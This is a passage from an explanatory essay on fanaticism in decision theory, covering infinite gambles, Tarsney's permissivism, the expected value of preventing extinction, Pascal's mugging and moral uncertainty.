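In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use John Conway's surreal numbers. With these numbers, an even chance of an infinite good or 10,000 is worth more than an even chance of the same infinite good or nothing, as it should be. But their theory covers only gambles with finitely many states, so it doesn't apply to the St Petersburg gamble.

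Ord's theory does, and uses the hyperreal numbers. An endless sequence of ordinary numbers represents each hyperreal. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … represents an infinite number called ω, and 2, 4, 6, … represents 2ω. To value a gamble, Ord goes through the possible amounts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and keeps a running total of each amount multiplied by its probability. For the St Petersburg gamble, the running total goes up by 1 at the amounts 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on:

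0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, …

After N amounts, the total is the base-2 logarithm of N, rounded down. The gamble is therefore worth the base-2 logarithm of ω, rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. A half chance of playing is worth exactly half as much.

This theory violates the continuity axiom of expected utility theory. The axiom requires that, given three options ranked from best to worst, a gamble between the best and the worst is less good than the middle one if the chance of the best is small enough. Suppose the three options are an eternity in heaven worth ω, the St Petersburg gamble and nothing. For every ordinary probability p above zero, a chance p of heaven is worth pω, which is more than the St Petersburg gamble is worth, so no such chance is small enough to satisfy the axiom. Ord suggests either giving up the axiom or letting the probabilities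 in it be infinitely small. He thinks both responses are reasonable, because some options in this theory are worth infinitely more than others.

This may not trouble a fanatic much. But an opponent will notice that the St Petersburg gamble compares to finite goods as heaven compares to the gamble, since any ordinary chance of playing it, however tiny, is worth more than any finite good.

There is a further problem with comparisons. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal if they agree at enough positions, and mathematicians can decide what counts as "enough" in different ways. Ord acknowledges that some values depend on this choice. One comparison that does so is between the St Petersburg gamble and a version in which every prize is larger by 1:

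| Amounts counted so far | Running total, original gamble | Running total, larger prizes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.875 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.875 |
| 17 | 4 | 4.9375 |

The gamble with the larger prizes is behind whenever the count reaches a power of 2, because its next prize comes one step later. If the powers of 2 count as enough positions, the original gamble gets a slightly higher value, even though the one with larger prizes pays more whatever happens. Ord treats a claim as settled only if it holds for every way of choosing which sets of positions count as enough, so it isn't settled that larger prizes are better. A fanatic would have to add stochastic dominance as a separate rule to reach that conclusion.

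Russell and Isaacs object more generally to assigning the gamble an infinite value. No outcome could be worth exactly as much as a St Petersburg ticket. Any finite sum is worth less than the ticket, and anything worth more than every finite sum is worth more than the ticket, because the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum. So if some possible outcome has the value Ord assigns to the gamble, dominance requires that outcome to be better than the gamble, even though the two have the same value.

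An infinite value wouldn't help Lin either. Ticket A would still be worth more to her than anything B could pay, and she would still end up $50 poorer.

### Whether to blame fanaticism or infinity

The contradiction between Anteriority and Superdominance does not depend on fanaticism. No outcome in the doubling table has a total above 1 or below −1, and nobody gives up a sure good for a long shot. Anyone attracted to Anteriority therefore has to restrict or drop it once infinite gambles are possible. This weakens the argument for fanaticism but doesn't show that fanaticism is false. The example of the two spacecraft probably weakens the argument more, because it doesn't require infinite gambles.

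Lin's losses are different, because the capped agent can play the same game, with the same endless list of prizes, and be content with a prize of 16. An infinite list of outcomes is harmless unless the agent also thinks that ever larger prizes are worth pursuing at ever smaller probabilities, as fanaticism requires. Finite games, such as the one with a limit of a million flips, also come very close to the same result, so it is hard to dismiss the infinite case as a mathematical curiosity.

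The objection supports a ceiling on utility rather than the rejection of fanaticism in general. People who ignore small probabilities can lose money in a more ordinary situation than Lin's, with just one coin and two boxes. Lin loses only if someone can learn the result of an infinite gamble and then offer her a trade, and uncertainty about how long humanity will last doesn't involve any such person. A fanatic can reasonably find Lin's losses less embarrassing than choosing a chocolate bar over the lives of 99n babies.

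## The middle position: rationality permits both attitudes

Fanatics think a rational person must prefer the long shot once its prize is large enough. Anti-fanatics think a rational person must sometimes prefer the safe option, however large the prize. Permissivists think both are wrong, because rationality requires neither preference. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that nobody can be anti-fanatical in every kind of choice without either ranking options in a circle or denying something nearly undeniable. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) also argues against fanaticism and defends a position between the two.

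### Small probabilities and small differences in probability

Tarsney uses "narrow" for theses about choices between a tiny chance and a certainty, such as Dyson's Wager. Narrow Fanaticism is in effect Wilkinson's thesis, restated as a requirement on what a rational person prefers. According to Narrow Anti-Fanaticism, a rational person must, for some pair of outcomes and some probability, prefer the better outcome for certain to a gamble that gives that probability of a prize and otherwise the worse outcome, however good the prize. Each thesis has a mirror image for losses.

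Real choices rarely look like this. A candidate isn't certain to lose without one person's vote, and money spent on preventing human extinction isn't humanity's only hope. The election and the survival of humanity already have some middling probability, and the voter or donor changes it very slightly. The table compares the two kinds of choice, with outcomes in lives saved:

| | Safe option | Long shot |
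| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow choice | 1 for certain | 0.000002 chance of 1,000,000, otherwise 0 |
| General choice | 0.499999 chance of 1,000,001, otherwise 1 | 0.500001 chance of 1,000,000, otherwise 0 |

In both rows, the long shot raises the chance of saving a million people by two in a million, while the safe option saves one more person whatever happens. Tarsney thinks anyone who finds the long shot fanatical in the top row will find it fanatical in the bottom row too. But a tail discounter who ignores probabilities below one in 10,000 refuses it in the top row and takes it in the bottom row, where no outcome is improbable.

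General Anti-Fanaticism covers both rows. It requires a rational person to have some sure improvement and some probability above zero for which they would always rather make that improvement to every outcome than move that much probability, or less, from any outcome to any better one. For instance, someone might always rather add twenty happy years to a person's life than raise the chance of any future, however good, by one in a trillion. The improvement can be a different concrete change in different outcomes, as long as it always replaces an outcome with a better one.

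### A circle of preferred exchanges

Tarsney shows that General Anti-Fanaticism conflicts with three principles:

- No Best Outcome: for every outcome, there is a better one.
- Minimal Dominance: if one outcome is better than another, a rational person prefers the first for certain to the second for certain.
- Acyclicity: if a rational person prefers each option in a series to the one before it, they don't prefer the first option to the last.

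No Best Outcome requires only that a slightly better outcome is always possible, such as one with an extra happy day. Value could therefore still have a ceiling that outcomes approach but never reach. The version of the argument about losses uses No Worst Outcome instead.

Suppose an agent's threshold is one third, which is absurdly high but keeps the circle short. The agent always prefers an extra happy year in every state to moving a third of the probability from any outcome to a better one. There are three equally likely states, and the agent starts with four happy years in each.

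| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Expected years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one exchange | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3.67 |
| After two | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3.33 |
| After three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each exchange adds a year in every state, then removes four years in one. To see why the agent accepts the first exchange, imagine a two-thirds chance of four years and a one-third chance of none. Replacing the outcome of no years with four years gives the starting position. Adding a year to every outcome gives the second row, so the agent prefers that row. The same reasoning applies to the next two exchanges. After all three, the agent has three years for certain, but by Minimal Dominance it prefers the four it started with. Its preferences therefore form a cycle, which Acyclicity forbids.

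A lower threshold only makes the circle longer. If the agent ignores shifts of one in a million, we need a million states and a million exchanges, each of which adds a year in every state and removes 1,000,001 years from one state.

An expected value maximiser refuses all three exchanges in the table, because each one lowers expected value by a third of a year. The agent with utility v/(1 + v) refuses only the first. It would accept the second and third, but it never reaches them because it has refused the first. To avoid the circle, an agent has to refuse at least one exchange, and whichever it refuses, it prefers a small shift in probability to a sure improvement.

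The argument resembles one that Derek Parfit published in 2003 about benefits to different people. Suppose we would always rather give one person an extra year of life than give everyone in a group an extra minute. If the group has more than 525,600 members and we face this choice once for each of them, everyone gains a year, which is less than the minutes would have given them. Parfit's opponents can limit their claim to benefits so slight, perhaps licks of a lollipop, that no number of them adds up to the larger benefit. Anti-fanatics can't limit their claim in the same way, because equal shifts of probability, however small, always add up to certainty if there are enough of them.

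### Two repairs for anti-fanatics

The usual ways of refusing Dyson's Wager don't satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism. Suppose the capped agent, with utility x/(x + 1,000), faces a one in a billion risk that the future will contain nobody, and otherwise it will contain 10²⁷ happy lives. This agent would rather remove six-tenths of that risk than add 1,000 happy lives for certain, because the extra lives add 0.5 to its utility if the future would otherwise be empty, but almost nothing if it is already full. The agent gives up a thousand lives to change a probability by less than one in a billion, which is the kind of choice the cap was supposed to prevent.

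Tarsney describes two theories that do better. Under Compact EU, some outcomes actually reach the maximum utility and others reach the minimum. Perhaps every world at least as good as a trillion long, happy lives counts as perfect for the purposes of choice. A large enough sure improvement then lifts every outcome to the maximum, and no long shot can beat that. (In the 2023 paper this theory nearly satisfies the general thesis. The 2026 book words the thesis so that it does.)

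In the circle above, suppose all the figures are tripled, so that each exchange adds three years in every state instead of one, and everything from three years up has maximal utility. The agent then goes from 12 years for certain to 9 years for certain, and is indifferent at every step. It escapes the circle only because it doesn't care whether it gets 12 years or 9. A defender has to say either that 12 years is no better, which denies No Best Outcome, or that a rational person need not prefer what is better, which denies Minimal Dominance. Tarsney finds the second less bad. It would be strange to decide that saving a life doesn't improve the world merely because that would make decision theory work better. But he finds neither version at all plausible, and it is hard to disagree, because an agent that would give up nothing to save a billion people because a trillion others are doing well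 has a worse problem than fanaticism.

Quantile Discounting keeps all the value and gives up Acyclicity. The agent ranks each prospect's possible results from worst to best and compares the two rankings position by position, for example median against median. If the safe option is better over a large enough share of positions and worse over a small enough share, the agent prefers it, no matter how much worse it is in those few positions. Unlike tail discounting, which ignores a small share of results only at the two ends, this rule can ignore a small share anywhere in the ranking. So if a donation would cut the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly below 50%, the agent ignores the difference and chooses the sure improvement.

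In the table of exchanges, the third row is better than the second at the bottom (2 against 1) and at the top (6 against 5), but worse in the middle (2 against 5). An agent that ignores anything up to 40% of the line-up therefore prefers the third row. The agent also accepts the other two exchanges, which bring it back to the row it started with.

Tarsney doesn't entirely rule out living with circles. An agent that ignores differences below 10⁻¹⁵ need not have any circle shorter than 10¹⁵ steps, and nobody will ever lead it through that many. But if the agent falls back on expected value for risks slightly above the threshold, three steps are enough, as they were for Cibinel's person with the million dollars. The agent can avoid short circles only by leaving many intermediate choices unranked, and an agent willing to do that has a better option than living with circles.

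### What Constrained Permissivism allows

Rational people can't be anti-fanatics everywhere, but this alone doesn't show that they must be fanatics somewhere. Tarsney needs two further premises, transitivity and completeness, to prove a version of that claim. Completeness requires a person to prefer one of any two options or to regard them as equally good. With these premises, it follows that for every sure improvement and every small probability, there is some case in which the person prefers a shift in probability of that size or smaller to the sure improvement. This conclusion is modest, since the capped agent already satisfies it.

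The 2023 paper's only argument against fanaticism was that it is counterintuitive. The 2026 book adds another, based on a trap much like Lin's. A fanatic takes the worse of two St Petersburg gambles because they foresee that they would swap the result of the better one, whatever it was, for a third, unplayed gamble with lower prizes than either. Tarsney regards this as strong evidence that such preferences are irrational, though he says he would be open to accepting the loss if the premises that lead to fanaticism, such as Anteriority, convinced him.

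If preferences had to be complete, this would make Narrow Anti-Fanaticism a requirement again. Someone who isn't allowed to prefer the long shot in every such case would have to rank the certain option at least as high in some of them, and strictly higher once the chance is a little smaller. Tarsney blocks this step by rejecting completeness. People can have preference gaps, where they neither prefer one option nor regard both as equally good. A small improvement to one option can reveal a gap. Suppose someone prefers neither saving 1,000 people for certain nor a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of 10²⁷ happy lives. If they thought the options equally good, they would prefer the certain option once it saved a 1,001st person. If they still prefer neither, they have a gap.

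Tarsney calls the resulting view Constrained Permissivism. It allows a person to maximise the expectation of any bounded utility function that rises with value and, more generally, to have preferences that satisfy Narrow Anti-Fanaticism. It also allows gaps in preference that make a person neither fanatical nor anti-fanatical. It forbids preferences that satisfy Narrow Fanaticism or General Anti-Fanaticism.

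So rationality permits both attitudes only up to a point, but for fanatics the limit can be extremely high. A person's utility can be proportional to value up to Graham's number of blissful lives, a number far too large to write out in ordinary notation, and level off only after that. Or they can leave the limit open and maximise expected value until someone offers them a gamble with infinite expected value. A rational person may rank any finite list of options with finite expected values exactly as an expected value maximiser would.

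Anti-fanatics have less freedom. The four rows of the table of exchanges are a finite list, and no rational person can rank them as that agent does. Permissivism also doesn't support the common reaction that it is irrational to trade a certain utopia for a one in a googol chance of something better. Tarsney counts this as a drawback of the view. Many people reject fanaticism because of that reaction, but permissivism permits almost all the choices they object to.

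### Can people with gaps avoid choosing badly?

Suppose the undecided person above is also undecided between the long shot and saving 999 people for certain. They could give up the certainty of saving 1,000 for the long shot, and then give up the long shot for the certainty of saving 999. Neither exchange goes against their preferences, but after both they save one fewer person and gain nothing in return.

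Tarsney replies that the gap allows this loss but doesn't force it, whereas the fanatic's preferences do force a loss. He explains how a rational person avoids the loss by treating preferences as intentions about later choices. Preferring one option to another means intending not to choose the second whenever the first is available. (On this account, someone with circular preferences intends to reject everything on offer.) A rational person must also rule out any plan that another available plan stochastically dominates. So before they give up the 1,000 for the long shot, they must intend not to exchange the long shot for the 999 later. In this way, their choices gradually fill in their gaps. Tarsney conjectures that this rule prevents every such loss for people with gaps, but he has no proof.

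The 2023 paper applies a similar idea to the circle. The person's only relevant preference at the start is for four years over three, and they treat each exchange they accept as a new preference. They may make the first two exchanges but must then refuse the third, because they now rank what they hold at least as high as the original four years, and so above three.

That avoids a certain loss, but not a nearly certain one. In the circle with a million states, the person may make 999,999 exchanges before they have to stop. They began with 1,000,001 years for certain and end with 999,999, except for a one in a million chance of 2,000,000. This violates no dominance rule, since the small chance of a better result is real. But someone who set out to avoid long shots has given up two sure years for a long shot worth only about one year in expectation. Tarsney concedes that pushing anti-fanaticism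 this far might be unreasonable, and denies only that it is obviously irrational.

Relying on plans also creates some tension. When fanatics propose to choose the better gamble and simply keep the result, Tarsney answers that a past decision has no authority over what a person now rationally prefers. The undecided person also relies on a past decision, but their plan doesn't override any preference they would otherwise have, so they lose nothing by their own standards in following it. That distinction seems fair, though the plan protects only people who stick to it, and Tarsney sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind.

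A more practical complaint is that a theory which allows nearly everything gives a donor little guidance. Tarsney acknowledges this, but answers that uncertainty about the rest of the world often makes the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant, so permissivists must choose it too. They are free to choose either option mostly in extreme cases. Whether that is enough guidance depends on how often real decisions are extreme.

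### Where this leaves the two sides

Wilkinson argues that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences, from declining attractive trades to letting events in ancient Egypt affect one's choices. Permissivism doesn't remove them. The capped agent still faces them, and Tarsney claims that a person may rationally accept them. Gaps in a person's ranking of options don't remove them either. Wilkinson never assumed that all options are comparable, and fanaticism in Wilkinson's sense is false if the long shot is merely unranked against the safe option. Someone with gaps who isn't a fanatic must therefore still reject one of the premises, such as Minimal Tradeoffs. But they can reject it without calling the trade bad, since it's enough that at some stage no larger prize makes them prefer the lower probability.

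Wilkinson's thesis is about which prospects are better, and Tarsney's is about which preferences are rational. Preferences that always followed Wilkinson's ranking would be fanatical, so both theses can be right only if rationality sometimes forbids preferring the better prospect. Few people on either side would want to say that, so the disagreement is real, and it depends largely on whether losses in infinite gambles are a sign of irrationality.

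Williamson and Bottomley object that expected utility theory prohibits reasonable preferences, so a permissive view should appeal to them. To resist Wilkinson, they need only show that a rational person may refuse Dyson's Wager, and Tarsney agrees that this is permissible. He is less likely to accept the preferences in Allais's cases, because they violate the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option never changes their order. One of his objections to tail discounting is that it violates this axiom and so exposes people to losses over a series of choices.

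The circle also limits weighted-linear theory. The theory gives every prospect a single number for its worth, so its preferences can't run in a circle, and it always ranks a better sure outcome above a worse one. Therefore, if there is no best outcome, it can't satisfy General Anti-Fanaticism, whatever the weights. For example, the agent with weight 1/(1 + v) turns down Dyson's Wager for the sake of one life. But if the future is otherwise almost certain to hold 10²⁷ happy lives, the same agent would rather eliminate a one in a billion risk of an empty future than add a thousand happy lives for certain.

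## What follows for expected-value reasoning in practice

A choice depends on the dispute over fanaticism only if the long shot has the higher expected value and no weaker principle settles the matter. If the long shot has the lower expected value, expected value maximisers reject it too. If it stochastically dominates the safe option, nearly all opponents of fanaticism have to take it. The clearest candidates for choices that do depend on the dispute come from philanthropy, where a donor can fund health programmes with well-measured results or try to make human extinction very slightly less likely.

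### Four expected lives for a dollar

In the 2026 book, Tarsney estimates what a dollar spent on preventing extinction achieves, using fairly cautious figures:

1. The chance of human extinction this century is 1%. This was the median answer of 89 forecasters with good track records in a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues. The median among 80 specialists was 6%.
2. A tenth of that risk, or 0.1%, comes from biotechnology.
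3. Spending $250 billion on biosecurity would cut this part of the risk by 1%, and so the total risk by 1 in 100,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie gave this as a lower bound in 2017.
4. If every dollar achieves the same, one dollar lowers the risk by 10⁻⁵ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹¹), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁷.
5. If humanity survives, ten billion people will live in each century for the next billion years, which makes 10¹⁷ lives.

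Multiplying the last two figures gives four expected lives per dollar. GiveWell estimates that its most cost-effective health programme, which provides vitamin A supplements, saves a life for about $3,500. Spending $3,500 on biosecurity would save 14,000 lives in expectation, but would have only about a one in 7 trillion chance of preventing extinction.

Whether that chance is small enough to ignore depends on how one divides up the spending. The whole programme lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000, far above Monton's threshold of about one in 2 quadrillion. Someone who ignores any chance of making a difference below that threshold would count a $13 donation but not a $12 one. Kosonen argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people can ignore small probabilities and still give priority to the far future.

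### Thorstad's objections

The fifth step is the most doubtful. The philosopher David Thorstad objects that surviving this century doesn't secure the next billion years, because humanity could die out in a later century. If the 1% risk recurs every century, humanity can expect to last about 100 centuries, which means 10¹² lives instead of 10¹⁷. On that assumption, biosecurity costs $25,000 per expected life, and the health programme is seven times more cost-effective.

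A higher estimate of the risk doesn't change the cost per expected life. If the risk is 10% in every century, the same spending removes ten times as much risk, but humanity's expected future is only a tenth as long, so the cost is still $25,000. The population could also be much smaller than the planet can support, as economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso have argued.

Defenders of the high estimate reply that we may be living in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing, perhaps because people have settled other planets. Thorstad doubts this too. But Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the hypothesis a probability below 0.1%, and even that much has a large effect on the average:

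| View of the future if humanity survives this century | Expected lives | Cost per expected life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten billion people a century for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | $0.25 |
| A 1% risk of extinction in every century | 10¹² | $25,000 |
| 0.1% credence in the first row, otherwise the second | 10¹⁴ | about $250 |
| One in a billion billion credence in 10⁵² lives | 10³⁴ | far below a cent |

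Bostrom estimates that a civilisation spread across the stars could support 10⁵² lives. Uncertainty about the size of an estimate tends to raise the expected number. If an estimate of 10¹⁷ is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low, the expected number is about 5 × 10¹⁷.

Thorstad answers that such replies give a disputed claim a non-trivial probability without offering much new evidence for it. The complaint is fair, but it matters less for the third row than for the fourth. Biosecurity beats the health programme as long as the first row has a probability above about 1 in 16,000, and a lower probability would need strong evidence about the distant future. In the fourth row, the credence could be 10²⁰ times smaller and biosecurity would still beat the health programme. No evidence could show whether a credence that small is right, or whether an equally small chance of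 the spending doing harm on the same scale cancels it out.

The expected value of the future may not exist. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution for the future's value that resembles the Pasadena game. In that game, a coin is flipped until it lands heads. If this happens on flip n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n if n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n if n is even. The possible results contribute 1, −1/2, +1/3, −1/4 and so on to the expected value. Added in that order, these terms come to about 0.69, but in other orders they can come to any number. Wilkinson proposes an extension of expected value theory that can handle such a future and still supports prioritising it. A donor who relies on the simple multiplication in the table therefore needs more than ordinary expected value theory to justify it.

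### When dominance already favours the long shot

Someone who rejects expected value theory may still have to fund biosecurity, because enough uncertainty about the rest of the world can make the option with the higher expected value stochastically dominant. Tarsney offers a practical rule for this. If the background has heavy tails and the prize is much larger than the background's spread, the long shot dominates roughly when

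chance of success > sure payoff ÷ spread of the background

The spread is the width of the range that holds the middle half of the probability.

The rule comes from comparing how much each option raises the chance of reaching a level of total value near the middle of that range. The sure payoff raises it by about half the payoff divided by the spread, since the spread contains half the probability. The long shot raises it by about half the probability of success, since the background falls short of that level about half the time. Comparing the two and cancelling the halves gives the rule. At lower levels, the heavy tails keep the comparison from getting much worse. For the two distributions Tarsney uses as illustrations, the Laplace and the Cauchy, the exact threshold is about 1.4 times the one in the rule.

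The rule doesn't include the size of the prize because, once the prize is much larger than the spread, a success already lifts the total past nearly every level that matters, and a larger prize adds almost nothing.

With smaller prizes, the chance of success needed for dominance is close to the chance needed for a positive expected value. In the 2018 paper, Tarsney considers a background that has a 95% chance of falling within a range of 1,000 lives, and a project with an even chance of causing one death. If the project might also save two people, the chance of saving them must be above 25% for the project to have a positive expected value, and above 25.2% for it to dominate doing nothing. If it might save 2,000 people instead, these thresholds are 0.025% and 0.3%, so dominance requires a chance twelve times higher.

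The real spread is large, because nobody knows to within a few billion how many people have ever lived, let alone how well they lived. Past vertebrates outnumber past people so heavily that the uncertainty about them is far greater, even if each counts for only a ten-thousandth as much as a person. Tarsney's argument uses a spread of about 10¹⁴ human lives.

The heavy tails come from uncertainty about the universe as a whole, since the number of galaxies has no known upper limit. If the tails were thin, a person considering more and more extreme totals would have to become ever more confident that the universe contains one amount of value rather than one unit less. Tarsney sees no evidence that could justify this confidence.

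With a spread of 10¹⁴, a donor who could save one life for $3,500 has to prefer spending the money on preventing extinction if doing so raises the chance of a vast future by more than about 10⁻¹⁴. The table also uses Benjamin Todd's more optimistic estimate that $100 billion would lower the total risk by one percentage point.

| Estimate of what $3,500 achieves | Increase in the chance of a vast future | Above the threshold? |
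| --- | --- | --- |
| Biosecurity figures, and a 1 in 100 chance that survival leads to a vast future | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ | no |
| Biosecurity figures, and a 1 in 1,000 chance | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | no |
| Todd's figures, and a 1 in 100 chance | 3.5 × 10⁻¹² | yes |
| 1% credence in Todd's figures, and a 1 in 100 chance | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | yes |

Tarsney seems too confident in thinking that a careful analysis would very probably find that preventing extinction dominates. The last row clears the threshold by a factor of less than four, and the spread is a rough guess. If only human lives count, the spread might be as small as 10⁹, and no row would come close to the threshold. A donor who relies on dominance may therefore need a view about how well ancient fish lived before deciding whether to fund pandemic prevention, and Wilkinson's objection about ancient Egypt was that nobody should need such a view.

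The rule has one clear advantage over ignoring small probabilities. It gives the same answer for donations of $12, $13 and $3,500, because the sure payoff and the chance of success both grow in proportion to the donation.

### Which conclusions still need fanaticism

The case for voting often doesn't depend on fanaticism. Suppose a vote takes an hour, which is about one part in 600,000 of a lifetime, and has a one in 100 million chance of deciding an election in which the better result is worth 1,000 lives. The expected gain is then about six times the value of the hour. Since 1,000 lives is tiny compared with a spread of 10¹⁴ in the background uncertainty, voting stochastically dominates staying at home if that uncertainty has heavy enough tails. Even someone who ignores probabilities below one in a million must then vote if they respect stochastic dominance.

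The case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on fanaticism either if Todd's figures are roughly right. With the biosecurity figures, it needs a principle stronger than dominance. When the alternative is saving one life, a long shot at saving 10¹⁷ lives has the higher expected value if its chance of success is above 10⁻¹⁷, but it dominates only if that chance is above about 10⁻¹⁴. Raising the prize to 10⁵² lives lowers the expected-value threshold to 10⁻⁵² but leaves the dominance threshold unchanged. The reply to Thorstad that a tiny credence in enormous stakes is enough therefore works only for people who already maximise expected value, or come close to it. Even fanaticism isn't sufficient, because it implies only that some prize is large enough, and that prize may be larger than 10¹⁷ or 10⁵² lives.

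Tarsney also describes someone with no symptoms who might be carrying a new pathogen that could wipe out humanity. Suppose that wearing full protective equipment for a year makes this person worse off by a hundredth of the value of a life and has a 10⁻²⁵ chance of saving humanity. If the future is worth 10⁵² lives, the equipment saves 10²⁷ lives in expectation, and an expected value maximiser wears it. Dominance requires wearing it only if the chance is above 10⁻¹⁶, so a permissivist can go to a restaurant without it.

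### Pascal's mugging

Pascal's mugger differs from a charity because he can choose the prize to suit his victim. Suppose an expected value maximiser thinks there is a one in 10²⁰ chance that the mugger will save a trillion people in return for a wallet. If the maximiser declines because the chance is too small, the mugger can promise to save 10⁴⁰ people instead. Anyone willing to lie could repeatedly take the maximiser's money this way.

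Fanaticism alone does not commit anyone to paying Pascal's mugger, because larger promises are harder to believe. If promising ten times as many lives makes the mugger ten times less credible, the expected number of lives stays the same however much he promises. He can succeed only if his credibility falls more slowly than that. In *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, an online discussion of Wilkinson's paper, one commenter suggests that the probabilities always fall fast enough to prevent this. Another replies that people can't assume this just to avoid an unwelcome conclusion, since evidence could in principle show otherwise.

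Wilkinson accepts Pascal's wager in the moral case but thinks the mugging is probably avoidable, because it requires another agent acting strategically. An expected value maximiser with a richer rule for strategic situations might be able to refuse. He calls this speculation and has no concrete proposal. A proposal could start from the fact that people known to pay will attract liars, which makes each new mugger less likely to be honest. But a mugger can make up for a million times as many liars by promising a million times as much. The richer rule would have to let people commit to refusing, even when paying has the higher expected value at the time.

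Another way out is to suppose that someone else might reward a refusal. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan 2023) proposes a "many muggers" response of this kind, in which a second mugger might reward anyone who turned down the first. It keeps classical decision theory, and it is plausible when the mugger is a stranger with no evidence of magical powers. However, the expected rewards for paying and refusing have to balance almost perfectly, because with 10⁵² lives at stake, a difference of 10⁻⁵⁰ in probability still changes the expected value by 100 lives.

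Kaczmarek, in *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, separates muggings from other long shots by comparing two offers with the same cost and the same expected value:

- **Mugger.** In return for some pocket change, a man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension.
- **Moonshot.** In return for some pocket change, a warlord promises to release medicine that will save millions of children if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn in seven days' time.

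Kaczmarek would walk away from the man but accept the warlord's offer. Snow in Los Angeles is very unlikely, but it fits our understanding of how the world works, whereas a successful spell would force us to abandon that understanding. He proposes that a rational person may ignore outlandish possibilities, however large the prize, but must take merely unlikely ones into account.

"Outlandish" is hard to define. Kaczmarek first tries measuring how much each possibility would change one's picture of the world, averaged over the pictures one finds credible. But suppose a person gives 49% credence to each of two opposed theories and 2% to a compromise between them. An event that only the compromise predicts can require the smallest average change, because the compromise lies halfway between the other two theories. The person could then ignore every other possibility and stake everything on a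 2% chance. Kaczmarek therefore counts an outcome as outlandish if it occurs only in models of the world that one scarcely believes and that together receive a tiny share of one's credence.

Kaczmarek's principle explains the two offers well, but it brings back a probability threshold, applied to models instead of outcomes. It may also let people ignore Dyson's Wager if they give very little credence to a universe with the structure that positronium computing needs. A fanatic who accepted the principle would still have to accept a gamble on 332 coin tosses, since a long run of heads isn't outlandish. Kaczmarek also admits that the warlord could be lying. His principle prevents only unlimited increases in the promised reward, because beyond some size nobody could deliver it by ordinary means.

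Tarsney's rule blocks those increases too. If the wallet contains $35, about a hundredth of the cost of saving a life, dominance can't require handing it over unless the chance that the mugger is honest exceeds about 10⁻¹⁶. Below that threshold, the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

### Moral theories one hardly believes

Fanaticism can also arise when every outcome is certain and the only doubt is about which moral theory is true. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, examines a leading proposal for such cases, by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord. They would have people score each option by the strength of the moral reasons for it under each theory, multiply each score by their credence in the theory, and choose the option with the highest total. Baker illustrates this with a lie that would avoid some trivial awkwardness:

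| | Kantian ethics (credence 1/3) | Utilitarianism (credence 2/3) | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell the truth | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Lie | −100 | 2 | −32 |

The person thinks lying is more likely to be right, but tells the truth because much more is at stake if Kant was right. This seems sensible, but a theory with still higher stakes can determine the choice even if the person has much lower credence in it.

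In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a firefighting robot with time to enter only one of two rooms. The first contains a collapsed person in plain view, and the second has an even chance of containing four people. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory that slightly favours the second room, scoring it −1 and the first room −2. It gives 1% credence to a theory of duty that strongly favours the first room, scoring it −1,000 and the second room −10,000. The expected scores are about −12 for the first room and −101 for the second, so a robot that maximises expected score follows the theory to which it gives only 1% credence. Szabo and colleagues prove that, on their definition of fanaticism, no rule is more fanatical than maximising the expected score.

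MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that whatever solves fanaticism about ordinary risks will probably also solve it for uncertainty about morality. Baker doubts this, because the usual solutions don't carry over easily. A person can have a capped utility function, but someone who is unsure about morality can't cap every theory they take seriously. Totalism has no cap, and a capped version of it is just another theory to consider alongside it. Suppose someone gives totalism a credence of one in a million, and every other theory they consider has a maximum score of 1,000. If an option creates 10¹⁷ happy lives, totalism alone adds 10¹¹ to its expected score. Arguments for bounded utility help only if they leave no doubt, and few philosophical arguments do. Baker also argues that neither risk aversion nor ignoring what one knows to be false is a straightforward solution.

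MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's second response is to rescale the theories statistically so that none has larger stakes overall. Baker objects that this discards the information that made the method attractive. If we rescale the two theories about lying so that each has the same gap between the options, the person lies, because they have more credence in utilitarianism. They would still lie if Kantian ethics treated the lie as a million times worse.

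Szabo and colleagues prefer to drop the most extreme scores before averaging, or to use the credence-weighted median score. Using the median stops the robot from following the 1% theory. But if someone gives 51% credence to a theory on which two options are almost equally good, and 49% to one on which the first is an atrocity, the median can still favour the first option.

Weighing rival views by credence and stakes could settle the dispute over fanaticism in the fanatic's favour. Suppose a donor gives 99% credence to permissivism and 1% to Wilkinson's view combined with expected value theory. Refusing a long shot is an enormous loss on the 1% view, while either choice is acceptable under permissivism, so the donor takes the long shot. To avoid this result, an opponent of fanaticism about prospects must also reject fanaticism about theories.

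Donors have an alternative because they can divide their money. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) develop a bargaining approach that supports giving each theory's preferred charities a share of the budget in proportion to one's credence in the theory. A theory with 1% credence then directs 1% of the budget, however high its stakes. The robot can't do the same because it has time to enter only one room.
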